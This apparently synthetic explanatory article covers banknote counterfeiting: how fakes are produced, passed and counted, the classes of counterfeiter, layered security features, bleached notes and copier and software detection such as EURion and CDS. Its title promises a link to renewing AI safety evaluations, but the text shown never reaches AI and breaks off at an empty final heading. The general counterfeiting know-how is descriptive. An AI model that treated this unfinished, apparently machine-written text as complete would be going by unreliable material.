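# Banknote redesign against counterfeiters, and what it suggests for renewing AI safety evaluations

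## How counterfeiting is carried out, policed and counted

Counterfeiting is the crime of making imitation money and spending it as genuine. Counterfeiters began with coins, and paper money made the crime more tempting. Chant (2004), in *Counterfeiting*, a study for the Bank of Canada, writes that notes cost a forger only a fraction of their face value to produce. Genuine notes also cost very little to print. The paper, ink, labor and direct overhead come to 11.3 cents for a US $100 note and 7.3 cents for a $20 note, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *How much does it cost to produce currency and coin?* (2025).

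The issuer of a note is the central bank or treasury that designs it and puts it into circulation, such as the Bank of Canada or the European Central Bank (ECB). Issuers try to make notes expensive for anyone else to copy but easy for everyone to check, because they cannot close the gap between cost and face value by spending $100 on every $100 note. They do this with security features, which are properties of a genuine note, such as a watermark, that are hard to copy and that a person or a machine can verify.

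Several bodies usually share the work. *Estimating the Volume of Counterfeit U.S. Currency in Circulation* (Judson, 2025) describes how they divide it in the United States. The Treasury decides on designs in consultation with the Federal Reserve and the Secret Service. The Treasury's Bureau of Engraving and Printing makes the notes, the Federal Reserve distributes them, and the Secret Service investigates counterfeits.

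### The path of a fake note

*A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), a National Research Council report advising the US government, divides the life of a counterfeit into production, stockpiling, passing and circulation. A counterfeiter prints a fake $100 note and may store it with others for a while. During that time the police can still confiscate it before any member of the public has lost anything. The counterfeiter profits only by passing the note, which means exchanging it for goods, services or genuine cash. A cashier who doubts the note can refuse it, and the Bank of Canada advises doing so politely, since the customer may be an innocent victim. Otherwise the cashier puts it in the till, and it may go out again as change.

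Few fakes reach the central bank, which is the last to check notes. In Canada, individuals and businesses catch 78 percent of fakes, according to a figure the National Research Council cites. Commercial banks catch others when shops deposit their takings, because bank counting machines detect fakes almost perfectly. Judson reports that the Secret Service receives about thirty passed fakes for every one that the Federal Reserve's machines detect.

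A US bank that finds a fake in a deposit may not return it to the depositor. Under the U.S. Secret Service's *Reporting Suspected Counterfeit Currency to the United States Secret Service* (2025), a bank with a description of the passer or the passer's car takes the note to the local police or a Secret Service field office. A bank with no such lead mails the note to a processing center in Washington, where staff treat it as counterfeit unless they determine otherwise and send back only genuine notes. Canadian fakes go to a Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) bureau for forensic examination. In the euro area, the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026) advises contacting the police or, depending on the country, the national central bank or a commercial bank.

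Whoever holds a counterfeit note when it is detected bears the loss. Chant stresses that this need not be the person who first took it from the counterfeiter, who may have spent it in good faith and lost nothing. The issuer does not reimburse the holder. The Bank of Canada's *Information on the prevalence of counterfeiting in Canada* (2025) says that it and every other central bank refuse reimbursement because it would reward counterfeiting and so produce more of it. The RCMP has added that reimbursement would give people less incentive to check their notes. A small food retailer with a 5 percent profit margin has to sell about $2,000 worth of goods to recover the loss from one fake $100 note.

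The rule gives people a reason to check notes before accepting them, but also a reason not to report fakes they have already accepted. Someone who turns in a fake loses its value and may also spend an afternoon answering police questions, so the National Research Council committee suspected that many holders would rather destroy it or keep it as a souvenir. Knowingly spending it is a crime. Equipment makers told the committee that some retailers avoided buying detection modules for their counting machines because they did not want to discover fakes that their own cashiers had accepted. The committee suggested one possible remedy, which was to pay people who turn in fakes, but only if the counterfeiter is convicted, so that counterfeiters could not cash in their own notes.

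Issuers worry about counterfeiting even at rates that look trivial. In 2001 a counterfeiting operation in Windsor, Ontario, put about 70,000 fake $100 notes into circulation. After the press reported it, 15 percent of retailers between Windsor and Montréal put up signs refusing $50 or $100 notes, according to the Bank of Canada. By Chant's count, there were fewer than three detected fakes that year for every 10,000 genuine $100 notes.

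The National Research Council committee's model of these flows also suggests why ease of checking matters so much. Suppose feature A discourages 10 percent of production and makes 90 percent of attempts to pass a fake fail, while feature B does the reverse. The same amount of fake money gets past the first cashier in both cases, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. But a fake faces a new check every time it changes hands, and it fails nine in ten of those checks under feature A but only one in ten under feature B. With assumed values for the remaining rates, the committee calculated that about three times as much fake money would circulate under B as under A. It had not fitted the model to field data and warned against basing policy on it, so the exact ratio means little. The argument about repeated checks still holds for any note that changes hands more than once.

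### Five classes of counterfeiter

The same committee sorted counterfeiters into five classes by their tools and methods.

| Class | Tools | Aim | How the notes reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Handwork, such as pasting new numerals on a $10 note to make it a $100 | Gain from a few altered notes | In person, often by distracting a cashier |
| Opportunist | Home scanner, printer and image software | A little extra money; typically a young adult trying it out | In person or through friends, a few notes at a time |
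| Petty criminal | The same equipment, plus better paper and inks | Repeated income, often over years | In person or through criminal associates |
| Professional criminal | Offset presses, high-end ink-jet printers, illegally obtained inks and paper | Large-scale profit, often as part of a wider criminal business | Criminal networks, from large stockpiles |
| State-sponsored | Specialty paper and intaglio presses, which print from engraved plates as the government does | Profit, and possibly a political goal such as weakening confidence in the dollar | Legitimate and criminal channels, often through people who do not know |

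According to Secret Service data for fiscal year 2005, $56.2 million in counterfeit notes was passed inside the United States. Ink-jet printers and copiers, which the National Research Council associates with opportunists and petty criminals, produced $31.3 million of this. Offset presses, typically used by professionals, produced $23.5 million. The remaining $1.4 million was in state-sponsored "supernotes", very high-quality fake $100 notes that the US government attributes to North Korea. Supernotes also made up $3.9 million of the $4.8 million recorded abroad. The split is rough because the type of criminal is inferred from the machine, and the Council's committee lists some professionals as using ink-jet printers.

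The classes matter because a defense against one can be useless against another. The committee judged that the security features then in use did not significantly deter professionals or states, but those groups keep stockpiles that police can raid. An opportunist who prints three $20 notes has no stockpile, so the defense has to work at the printer or at the shop counter. The boundaries between classes also shift. *Is That Real?* (2006), an earlier National Research Council report that called the opportunists "hobbyists", warned that cheaper equipment and online contacts could let a petty criminal operate like a professional without prior links to the underworld.

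### Passed, seized and still circulating

Police record a counterfeit as passed if someone accepted it before it was detected, and as seized if police confiscated it before it entered circulation. Only passed counterfeits cost the public money, and seizures vary widely from year to year. According to the RCMP's *Statistics pertaining to counterfeit Canadian currency* (2026), passed notes in Canada fell from 17,504 in 2016 to 15,332 in 2022, while seized notes rose from 3,362 to 53,630. The combined total more than tripled, even though Canadians accepted fewer fakes. Quercioli and Smith (2015), in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, found similar volatility in American seizures and attributed it to chance discoveries, some of them very large.

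Even specialists can get counterfeiting figures wrong. The text of the National Research Council report gives seizures of about $100 million in 2004 and passed notes of less than $15 million a year, and cites this as proof of how well the Secret Service disrupts stockpiles. Its table for fiscal 2005 shows the opposite pattern, with $35.0 million seized and $61.0 million passed. Judson's series, with $43.4 million passed inside the country in fiscal 2004, supports the table.

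To compare years or currencies, issuers usually express counterfeiting in parts per million (ppm), the number of passed counterfeits found in a year for every million genuine notes in circulation. The Bank of Canada counted 18,942 passed counterfeits in 2020 against 2,388 million genuine notes, or 7.9 ppm. The ECB reported 444,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2025, a rate of 14 ppm.

These rates are flows: they add up what people found over twelve months. A stock is the quantity in circulation at a single moment, and nobody can count it directly. Judson estimated that at most $30 million in fake dollars was circulating in the United States in fiscal 2023, or about 1 note in 40,000, and more likely about $15 million, or 1 in 80,000. Now, 1 in 40,000 is 25 per million, and it is tempting to set that beside the euro's 14 and conclude that fake dollars are nearly twice as common as fake euros. The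 comparison fails because the two numbers measure different things. If the numbers hold steady, the link between them is how long a fake survives:

stock = yearly flow × average life in years

Secret Service investigators think that a fake dollar note stays in circulation for about a month. If the same were true of euros, 14 fakes found per million notes over a year would mean 14 × 1/12, or about 1.2 per million, in circulation at any moment (roughly 1 in 860,000). This figure only illustrates the conversion, because the one-month estimate is for dollars.

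By the same formula, the $102 million in fakes that the American public accepted in fiscal 2023 implies about $8.5 million circulating at a time, if a fake lasts one month. Judson reached a similar figure using Federal Reserve data. The Fed's machines flagged 7.6 suspected fakes in every million $100 notes they processed, and scaling such rates up to all the notes in the country gives at most $9.6 million. That is probably too low, because commercial banks remove most fakes before sending their notes to the Fed. The $30 million ceiling allows for those missing fakes.

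An earlier Secret Service estimate, which the National Research Council passed on, was much higher. It put the counterfeit money in circulation at up to five times the amount the authorities recovered each year. In a steady state, a ratio of five would require the average fake to survive for five years. That is hard to reconcile with investigators' experience, as Judson describes it, that fakes rarely last more than a couple of transactions. Some uncertainty remains because no record includes the fakes that holders quietly tear up.

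### An arms race with one side in charge of the rules

Counterfeiting is an arms race in that each side's best move depends on the other's last one. Quercioli and Smith model it as two linked games. In the "cat and mouse" game, counterfeiters decide how good a fake to make, and the people who receive notes decide how much time and attention to spend checking them. Better fakes get past the same amount of checking more often, and more careful checking can make better fakes worth producing. In the "hot potato" game, the holders of notes play against one another. The more carefully the next person will check a note, the more reason the current holder has to check it before accepting it, because the next person may refuse a fake and leave the holder with a worthless note.

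For most of the twentieth century, making a convincing fake required engraved plates and an offset press, which were hard to hide, and long print runs that were kept in storage. Color copiers and ink-jet printers then let counterfeiters print on demand. Chant reports that in Canada the share of detected fakes that had already reached circulation rose from 74 percent in 1993 to 94 percent in 2001. US authorities responded with new designs intended to keep "a step or two ahead", in the National Research Council's words. Offset printing has since come back in Canada, accounting for 201 of the fakes that the RCMP recorded in 2014 and for 111,077, or 60 percent, in its provisional count for 2025. Only 42,175 fakes of any kind passed that year, so police must have seized at least 68,000 of the offset fakes, which fits Chant's point that presses go with stockpiles.

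The race is a managed one because the issuer sets its terms. Each issuing authority chooses its own security features, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), a body of 32 central banks and note-printing authorities. The authorities also decide when a new design appears and what happens to the old one. The law reserves printing to the issuer and makes copying a crime, so counterfeiters can only respond to the issuer's choices. The issuer doesn't pay the full cost of a redesign, however. The Bank of Canada spent close to $20 million developing its Frontiers series of polymer notes, and it estimates that banks, shops and the vending and gaming industries spent $100 million adjusting their machines to accept them.

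## Layered security features and the counterfeiters each one stops

A copier or scanner shines light on one side of a note from a fixed angle and records the color reflected from each point. A printer then puts flat ink on ordinary paper. Most security features rely on a property that this process loses, such as raised ink or an image that appears only when the note is held up to the light. Counterfeiters with printing presses can get closer to a genuine note, but they also need special paper and inks that suppliers do not sell openly.

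### How the main features work

The paper is itself a security feature. The National Research Council's 2007 report describes US currency paper as about three-quarters cotton and one-quarter flax, all of it from a single supplier. The paper contains no starch. It also lacks the fluorescent whiteners common in commercial paper, so it stays dull under an ultraviolet lamp while office paper glows. This test can give the wrong result, however, because a genuine note can pick up whiteners from laundry detergent (National Research Council, *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design*, 1993).

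Intaglio printing gives a note its raised feel. Engravers cut the design into a metal plate. The press fills the grooves with thick ink, wipes the surface clean and squeezes the paper against the plate at 7,500 to 15,000 pounds per square inch. The paper comes away embossed, with lines of ink about a fiftieth of a millimeter thick that a fingertip can detect. Engravers can also vary the width and depth of the grooves to shade a portrait in a way that flat printing does not match. People who handle a lot of cash often reject a fake because it feels wrong, before they look for any specific feature, though the raised feel fades as a note wears.

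A watermark is an image formed by differences in the density of the paper. It is visible when the note is held up to a light and almost invisible when the note lies on a table. The security thread is a plastic strip embedded in the paper, less than two millimeters wide on the first US notes to have one. It carries the letters "USA" and the denomination, and under ultraviolet light it glows a different color in each denomination, for example blue in a $5 note and red in a $100. Copiers work by reflected light, so they miss both features. Counterfeiters can imitate either one well enough to pass a quick look, but the details are harder to reproduce. The 1993 committee examined a forged note whose thread had lettering on it and did not find it fully convincing.

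Color-shifting ink contains tiny flakes, each with a transparent film inside. Some light reflects from the top of the film, and some passes through and reflects from the bottom. The two reflections reinforce each other at wavelengths (λ) that satisfy a simple condition:

2 × n × d × cos θ = m × λ

Here d is the thickness of the film, n is its refractive index, θ is the angle between the light inside the film and a line perpendicular to it, and m is a whole number. Tilting the note increases θ, which reduces cos θ and so shortens the wavelength. For a film with an index of 1.4, viewing the note at 45 degrees instead of straight on shortens the wavelength by about 14 percent, so the color shifts from green (550 nanometers) to blue (about 475). Real flakes also contain metal layers, which change the exact figures. A copier scans the note from one angle and records one color. Manufacturers must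 deposit the films in a vacuum and control their thickness very precisely, which the 1993 committee considered beyond most counterfeiters, though not all.

Holograms also change with the viewing angle, because a very fine pattern on their surface sends different colors or images in different directions. The 1993 committee left them off its list for immediate use because the samples failed the US government's tests for crumpling and laundering, and a worn hologram is easier to imitate than a new one. Two decades later, the redesigned $100 note instead used a strip of tiny lenses, 650,000 of them according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New $5 bill aims to thwart counterfeiters*. The lenses magnify small images printed beneath them, and tilting the note changes which part of each image is visible. Banking Exchange's *How today's designs aim to thwart counterfeiters* describes bells and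 100s that move with the note. CashEssentials' *Banknote security features increasingly high tech* explains that they slide up and down when the holder tilts the note from side to side, and from side to side when the holder tilts it up and down.

Microprinting relies on size alone, and it has become less effective over time. The letters on US notes are about 0.2 millimeters tall, with strokes 0.05 millimeters wide. In 1993 most copiers blurred them, although the committee warned that newer machines would not. By 2007, cheap home scanners captured 2,500 pixels per inch, or one pixel about every 0.01 millimeters, so each stroke was about five pixels wide and easy to record. Printing the letters cleanly was still difficult.

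Some countries print banknotes on polymer, a plastic, instead of paper. Its smooth surface takes finer print, and the issuer can leave part of the note clear as a window. A copier records only what lies behind the window, and a copy printed on paper is not transparent. In 1993, when Australia had just issued a plastic $10 note, the National Research Council committee saw too little advantage to justify converting US production. It objected that plastic cannot hold a true watermark, and that nobody could restrict the sale of thin plastic as the government restricts currency paper. Canada later accepted the cost of converting and issued its Frontiers notes on polymer.

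Other features are invisible to people. Infrared inks absorb light just beyond the red end of the spectrum, so an inexpensive sensor can detect a clear pattern in an area that looks uniform to the eye. Magnetic inks give a signal as the note passes a reading head, and a color copy contains neither kind of ink.

### Who can check each feature

Issuers divide features into three levels by who can check them. People can check public features unaided, by touching the note, tilting it or holding it up to a light. Machine-readable features need a device, which may be a cheap ultraviolet lamp or a bank's sorting machine. Only the issuer can check covert features. The US Federal Reserve, for example, has a proprietary reader that measures more properties than commercial machines do. One object can serve more than one level. Anybody can read the lettering on a security thread by holding the note up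 to a light, but they need an ultraviolet lamp to see the thread glow.

People and machines rely on largely separate features. According to the National Research Council, the simplest commercial readers sensed one property and the best sensed ten or more, mainly magnetic, infrared and ultraviolet patterns and the printed image. The readers ignored the watermark, the color-shifting ink and the microprinting, which are hard for a sensor to find or verify. A fake that fools a cashier can therefore still fail at a bank. The separation also left blind people with little protection, since they could judge a US note by its feel but could not tell a $5 from a $50 without a machine.

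### Which counterfeiters the features stop

The National Research Council's 2006 report matched the features on US notes to the five classes of counterfeiter.

| Class | Features that the committee listed as deterrents |
|---|---|
| Primitive | Fine lines and microprinting; security thread |
| Opportunist | Paper quality and watermark; special inks and printed images; fine lines and microprinting; security thread |
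| Petty criminal | Fine lines and microprinting; special inks and printed images |
| Professional criminal | Machine-readable features |
| State-sponsored | Machine-readable features |

The committee also graded individual features. It rated the watermark's deterrent value as high against primitive counterfeiters and opportunists, good against petty criminals, and low against professionals and states. It rated the fluorescent thread slightly higher, with "some" value against professionals. The committee based these grades on its reasoning about each class's tools and called them highly qualitative.

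The largest gap is in the last two rows, which list no public feature. Machine-readable features only partly fill it, because a bank's counting machine may catch a professional's fake, but only after the counterfeiter has spent it. That may explain why the committee had more confidence in police raids against these two classes of counterfeiter.

Even the features with high grades depend on how people check them. A primitive counterfeiter who pastes new numerals onto a genuine $10 note leaves its real watermark and thread in place. Those features expose the fake only if the cashier notices that they belong to a $10.

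The committee listed more features against opportunists than against any other class of counterfeiter, yet opportunist counterfeiting had grown substantially. Many opportunists don't try to copy the harder features, and the committee concluded that such features cannot stop people from making bad copies as long as cashiers accept them.

### What another layer adds

The National Research Council calls the combination of features on a note a layered defense. Suppose that a note has three features, and that checking any one of them catches half of all fakes. If the checks are independent, a fake that passes one is no more likely to pass the others. The share that escapes all three is then

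0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5 percent.

Suppose instead that one technique defeats all three features, and that half of all fakes use it. Each check still catches half of the fakes, but they all catch the same half, so the second and third checks catch nothing the first missed, and 50 percent of fakes escape.

Between these extremes, even a small common weakness matters. Suppose one-fifth of fakes use a technique that defeats every feature, and the checks are independent for the rest. If each check still catches half of all fakes, it misses 37.5 percent of the rest, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. The share escaping all three checks is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375³, or about 24 percent, nearly twice the 12.5 percent that would escape if the checks were independent for all fakes. Adding ten more features with the same weakness would not bring that share below 20 percent.

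The features may also share a weakness in the person checking them. If cashiers looked at only half of the notes they accepted, three perfect features together would catch half of the fakes, the same as any one of them alone.

Fine lines, microprinting and subtle background colors are all flat images that people view in reflected light, so better scanners, software and printers weaken all of them at once. The National Research Council concluded in 2007 that digital printing had left the protection from such images "highly diminished", while features that depend on transmitted light or complex optical effects still posed a substantial challenge to opportunists. A designer therefore gains more from adding a watermark to a finely printed note than from adding finer print.

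An earlier review, in an appendix published by the National Academies, similarly ranked threads, watermarks and other changes within the paper first among defenses against copying, ahead of complex printed designs and color-shifting inks. That ranking assumes that the counterfeiter cannot get genuine paper.

### Bleached notes

Some counterfeiters get genuine paper by washing the ink off a low-value note and printing a higher value on it. According to the Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *The U.S. Treasury, Federal Reserve And U.S. Secret Service Announce the Redesign* (2006), investigators had found a pattern of counterfeiters turning $5 notes into $100s. The fakes deceived people because the two denominations had their security features in similar places. All US notes are also the same size, and the $5 was the lowest denomination with both a watermark and a security thread.

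A bleached $5 passes several checks because its paper is genuine. The paper has the right texture, contains no starch for a detector pen to react to, and shows a thread and a watermark of a face when held up to the light. For a cashier who looks only for the presence of each feature, these amount to a single check, which makes this the 50 percent case or something worse.

A cashier can still catch the same note by looking at what the features depict. The watermark shows Abraham Lincoln, although a $100 should show Benjamin Franklin. The thread is lettered with the wrong denomination and glows blue instead of red under ultraviolet light. The $5 also has no color-shifting ink, so the counterfeiter still has to imitate the numeral that changes color on a $100. Some layers still worked, but they required people to know more and look more closely.

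The 1993 committee foresaw the problem. It recommended adding watermarks to US notes, and noted that a different one for each denomination would help deter bleaching. It also recommended varying the thread's position or width between denominations by "an obvious amount". The government gave each denomination its own watermark portrait, but busy people can easily miss a faint portrait, and the portraits on the $5 and $100 were in the same place.

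The redesigned $5, issued on March 13, 2008, made the difference easier to see. A large numeral 5 replaced Lincoln in the watermark to the right of the printed portrait, so a cashier no longer had to recognize a face to notice that something was wrong. A second watermark, a column of three small 5s, was added on the left, and the thread moved from the left of the portrait to the right. A Secret Service spokesman told The Christian Science Monitor that the features were now in "distinctly different locations" from those on the $100.

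This protected people only against fakes on the new paper. Old $5 notes remained valid, so counterfeiters could go on bleaching them until they wore out. The Federal Reserve, Department of the Treasury and U.S. Secret Service's *The New $5 Bill and Counterfeit Deterrence* therefore told people to check that the watermark in a $100 note showed Franklin. The $10 and $20 also kept portrait watermarks. In 2006 the government had said that bleaching was not a significant economic problem and that the redesign was meant to keep it from becoming one.

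The later $100 note added a stronger barrier against counterfeiters who bleach lower-value notes and reprint them. A moving-image strip runs through its paper, and no other US denomination had one when the note appeared, so a bleached lower-value note lacks it. Euro notes also differ in size, with each denomination longer than the one below, so the paper of a €5 note is too small for a €100.

### Secrecy and disclosure

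Anything an issuer tells the public about a security feature also reaches counterfeiters, but a public feature works only if people know about it. The United States began adding security threads with its Series 1990 notes, and by 1993 they were in 45 percent of the $50 and $100 notes in circulation. The National Research Council committee thought that most people still did not know about the thread or how to check it, which wasted much of its value. By contrast, a publicity campaign for the redesigned $20 note raised public recognition of its features to 85 percent.

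Issuers can at least control when they disclose a design. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing's *Currency Redesign* explains that the US government usually reveals a new note six to eight months before issuing it, because revealing it earlier would help counterfeiters and confuse the public. The government cannot keep the note entirely to itself until then, because manufacturers need samples to prepare the more than 10 million machines worldwide that handle US currency.

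A covert feature needs no publicity but protects fewer people. If only the central bank has the device that reads it, cashiers can't use it, and a fake may change hands many times before the central bank sees it. Counterfeiters may also discover the feature. The 1993 committee rejected one proposal for a hidden printed code because it thought a determined professional would find it. It preferred to print some visible features on notes without announcing them until a new threat made them necessary, so that the public could then start using features already in circulation.

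Machine-readable features have a different weakness. Shops need to be able to buy the readers, which means that counterfeiters can obtain them too and revise their fakes until the machine accepts them. The National Research Council committee raised this danger in 2007 and suggested building readers that flag such attempts. (Detection systems inside copiers and image software face a similar problem once people learn what triggers them.)

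One proposal would have removed much of the conflict between secrecy and disclosure. Papermakers would scatter short optical fibers through the paper, giving each note a random three-dimensional pattern. The issuer would measure the pattern, encrypt the result with a secret key and print the encrypted code on the note. Anyone with a suitable reader could decrypt the code with a public key and compare it with the fibers. A counterfeiter who knew how the system worked still could not reproduce an existing pattern or produce a valid code for a new one. A prototype read patterns at a speed equivalent to more than 40 notes a second. But the full check would need a machine, and the system would have to allow for wear changing the pattern. In 1993 the National Research Council committee recommended it only for long-term development, and knew of no currency that used it.

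### The complaint about too many features

Layering encourages issuers to keep adding features, but people have limited attention. The 2007 National Research Council report warned of "feature overload", in which a busy design obscures the features that people need to see. Old notes make this worse because cashiers have to remember which features belong to each series. Ward writes in *The Paradox of Counterfeit Deterrence and Detection* that people admire the eye-catching features of a new note only the first two or three times they look at it.

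The usual reply is that nobody has to learn every feature. The 1993 committee advised issuers to put multiple features on a note but announce only as many as users could manage. The U.S. Currency Education Program follows this approach by promoting three key features for each of the $5, $10 and $20. Machines can check others, and some features help even when people cannot name them, because they contribute to the familiar look and feel that most people rely on. To help people find microscopic text, Zlotnick, McConnell and Moran recommend printing it in rows that start at a readable size and shrink, though they accept that the larger text may be easier to imitate.

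A short list is easy to remember, but it also limits how many layers an ordinary person will use, so the choice of features matters. The list for the $5 consists of its two watermarks and its thread. All three are checked by holding the note up to the light, so a cashier who skips that step misses all of them. The lists for the $10 and $20 include a color-shifting numeral, which the cashier can check by tilting the note.

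## Keeping copiers, scanners and image software from reproducing notes

The features described so far make a copy look or feel wrong, but somebody still has to notice. Central banks have also tried to stop people from making copies, by persuading manufacturers to build banknote detection into copiers, scanners, printers and image software. They began in the early 1990s, when office machines were starting to do work that had previously required someone trained in printing.

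### From printing shops to home printers

In 1985 only two companies sold color copiers, each for more than $40,000. Twenty-one companies made color copiers or printers by 1992. The National Research Council forecast in 1993 that annual US sales of ink-jet, laser and similar color printers would grow from 121,000 in 1991 to nearly 2.5 million in 1995. It expected an ink-jet printer to cost $1,000 or less by then, and a home computer with a scanner and color printer about $2,500.

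At the time, offset printing still produced 90 percent of fake dollars. Office copiers accounted for about $1 million in fakes in 1990, $2 million in 1991 and $6 million to $8 million in 1992. Ink-jet fakes had been almost unknown before October 1992, but over the next nine months the Secret Service recorded 205 apparently unrelated cases, totaling only about $66,000. Of the 115 cases involving $20 notes, 41 consisted of one or two notes. The committee concluded that casual counterfeiters were a greater threat to US currency than professionals, because they would be too numerous and too scattered for the police to trace. Its example was an office worker who suddenly needs a few hundred dollars and tries the color copier at the end of the day.

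The change came quickly. Quercioli and Smith used Secret Service records to calculate what percentage of passed fakes came from digital equipment, leaving out fakes from Colombia:

| Note | 1995 | 1998 | 2000 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 97.4 | 98.1 |
| $10 | 4.1 | 85.4 | 91.3 | 97.8 |
| $20 | 13.9 | 88.2 | 92.6 | 98.5 |
| $50 | 30.5 | 84.9 | 92.5 | 87.2 |
| $100 | 12.1 | 53.1 | 60.8 | 55.2 |

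Ink-jet printers took over where a mediocre copy was good enough. The $100 note is the exception. People examine high-value notes more closely, and each one that passes earns the counterfeiter more, so a better and more expensive fake can pay for itself.

The level in 1995 is less certain than the trend. The National Research Council reported in 2006 that less than 1 percent of fakes detected in the United States in 1995 were digital, far below the figures in the table. Leaving out Colombian fakes raises the digital share, but not enough to explain the whole gap, because Colombia reportedly supplied about 40 percent of fake dollars. The Council's digital share for 2005, 54 percent, measures value instead of the number of notes, and it includes seized fakes and foreign offset work.

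Police raids followed the same pattern. According to the US Treasury Department's *The Use and Counterfeiting of United States Currency Abroad, Part 3* (2006), 29 of the counterfeiting operations that authorities shut down in the United States in fiscal 1995 were digital, or 18.9 percent. In fiscal 2005, 598 of 611 were digital, or 98 percent. (An operation could be one person with a printer, so this share is little evidence of how much money each method produced.) The cost of starting an operation had also fallen sharply. *On the Threat of Counterfeiting* (Li and Rocheteau, 2008) cites a Treasury estimate that a counterfeiter could make reasonably deceptive notes for as little as $300.

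Canada went through the same shift. Counterfeiters there moved from offset presses to color copiers, and then to scanners and ink-jet printers. At one point the Royal Canadian Mounted Police attributed less than 2 percent of Canadian fakes to offset presses. Offset printing later returned, which shows that such a shift can reverse.

### Fewer fakes for the police to seize

Cheap printing also changed where fakes turned up. According to Quercioli and Smith, the authorities seized about 90 percent of fake dollars before they reached the public between 1970 and 1985, but only about 20 percent between 2000 and 2007. For $5, $10 and $20 notes, the ratio of seized fakes to those passed to the public fell by 80 percent between 1995 and 1998.

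Quercioli and Smith consider digital production the main cause of the decline. Counterfeiters who print on demand keep no stockpile to raid, and the ratio fell most steeply in the years and denominations in which digital fakes took over. But something else probably started the decline, because the ratio began to fall in 1986 and copiers were still producing only about $1 million in fakes four years later.

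The fall in the ratio also makes the public's losses look worse than they were. Passed fakes rose by about a third between 1990 and 2007 relative to the amount of genuine money in circulation, so most of the fall in the ratio came from the disappearance of large seizures. The police had lost much of their chance to intervene after fakes were printed and before they were passed.

### Marks that copiers recognize

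In January 1993, the central banks of the Group of Ten (G10) industrial countries and European banknote printers set up Special Study Group 2 (SSG-2) to deal with color copiers. According to Armand's *Executive Summary of SSG-2 Activities*, the Bank of Japan suggested bringing in the Japanese copier manufacturers. The group encouraged the manufacturers to develop copiers that would recognize banknotes and would not copy them.

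By 1995 SSG-2 had approved work on two kinds of system, called the "finger print" and the "shut down pattern" in the minutes of a US government committee (ACD Steering Committee, 1995). A shut-down pattern is a mark on the note that makes a copier stop. The United States and Japan both planned to use one from Omron, a Japanese electronics company, with certain marks reserved for their own notes.

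The best-known pattern of this kind is the EURion constellation, five small circles repeated across part of a note. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, identified it on euro notes in 2002 after a color copier would not copy them, and named it after the euro and the constellation Orion. Designers often hide the circles in the artwork, and on recent US notes they are the zeros in small yellow numerals. Many people believe EURion is the Omron pattern, but the central banks have not published how it works.

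The "finger print" was probably the tracking code that many color laser printers and copiers add to every page as a grid of tiny yellow dots. Investigators can use it to trace a fake to the machine that made it, but it doesn't prevent copying. *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history compiled from government documents, dates the system to about 1993 and reports that some 23 countries were receiving the decoding software by 1998. Much of this became public only because EFF, an American digital-rights group, requested the records from ten federal agencies.

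### The Counterfeit Deterrence System

Detection in copiers did not stop people from counterfeiting with a scanner, a computer and a printer. In May 2000 the G10 governors authorized SSG-2 to develop a system against counterfeiting on personal computers, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Press release by the Chairman of the Governors* (2000). The Bank for International Settlements' *Central banks and technology industry join to combat banknote counterfeiting* (2004) announced the resulting Counterfeit Deterrence System (CDS) in March of that year. By then SSG-2 had grown into the CBCDG, the central banks' counterfeit deterrence group.

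The system relies on a digital watermark, which consists of slight variations in the printed artwork that software can detect but people do not normally notice. It is unrelated to the watermark in a note's paper. Digimarc, an American company, supplies the technology. When a user tries to reproduce a protected note, a participating program or device detects the watermark and stops. According to Mitchell in *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*, the user then sees a message that the application does not support unauthorized processing of banknote designs. The message directs the user to a website with each country's rules on reproducing notes.

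Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that the central banks gave the code to the imaging industry free of charge. They supplied it as a closed module, so manufacturers could add it to products without learning how it recognized a note. Murdoch, a Cambridge researcher who studied the detector from outside, noted in *Software Detection of Currency* (2004) that even developers whose software contained it did not know how it worked. He found it in Adobe Photoshop, Paint Shop Pro, Hewlett-Packard printer drivers and Canon scanner software.

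The arrangement has lasted. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS*, a current help page, confirms that Photoshop still blocks detailed images of banknotes at the central banks' request. Digimarc's contract runs to the end of 2029. The group had 27 members in 2004 and now has 36, according to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *About CBCDG*, although the group's FAQ gives 32. The members are the European Central Bank and institutions from 35 countries, mostly in Europe. China, India, Russia and Brazil are not among them.

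### The complaints of lawful users

Adobe added the system to Photoshop CS, released in November 2003, and left it out of the instructions at the central banks' request. Within two months, a customer discovered it when trying to open an image of a $20 note. *Cat's out of the bag* (Foster and Connor, 2004), a chain of emails involving the Federal Reserve and Adobe, shows that both organizations had expected an outcry. Connor, a product manager at Adobe, drafted a public reply conceding that the software would stop people from scanning their own notes even for a legal purpose. He advised them to ask their central bank for approved images instead.

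The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004) describes the case of Jason Sheldon, a British designer who had written permission from the Bank of England to reproduce its notes. Adobe's support staff told him to ask the Bank for special notes that Photoshop would accept, but the Bank had never heard of them. The US authorities did offer usable images. Because the detector cannot tell whether a user has permission, lawful users depend on each central bank to provide an alternative.

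Security experts disagreed about the secrecy. In CBS News' *Secret Software Angers Customers*, Bruce Schneier called CDS a great system that stopped casual counterfeiters without affecting privacy. Gene Spafford of Purdue University thought Adobe should have prominently told its customers about the software, and wondered how closely the company had been able to examine code it had not written. His concern about examining the code applies to any closed module, since the manufacturer has to answer for a component it cannot fully inspect.

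Some customers feared that the same method would later block copyrighted or sexually explicit images. The central banks said that CDS could not track anyone's use of a computer, and Adobe denied having wider plans. But the history of the tracking dots gives the customers' concern some support. Officials had justified the dots as a defense against counterfeit money, yet by 2007, according to *Tracking dots in printers*, the European police agency Europol was handling more tracing requests about other documents than about forged euros.

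### What the system can and cannot stop

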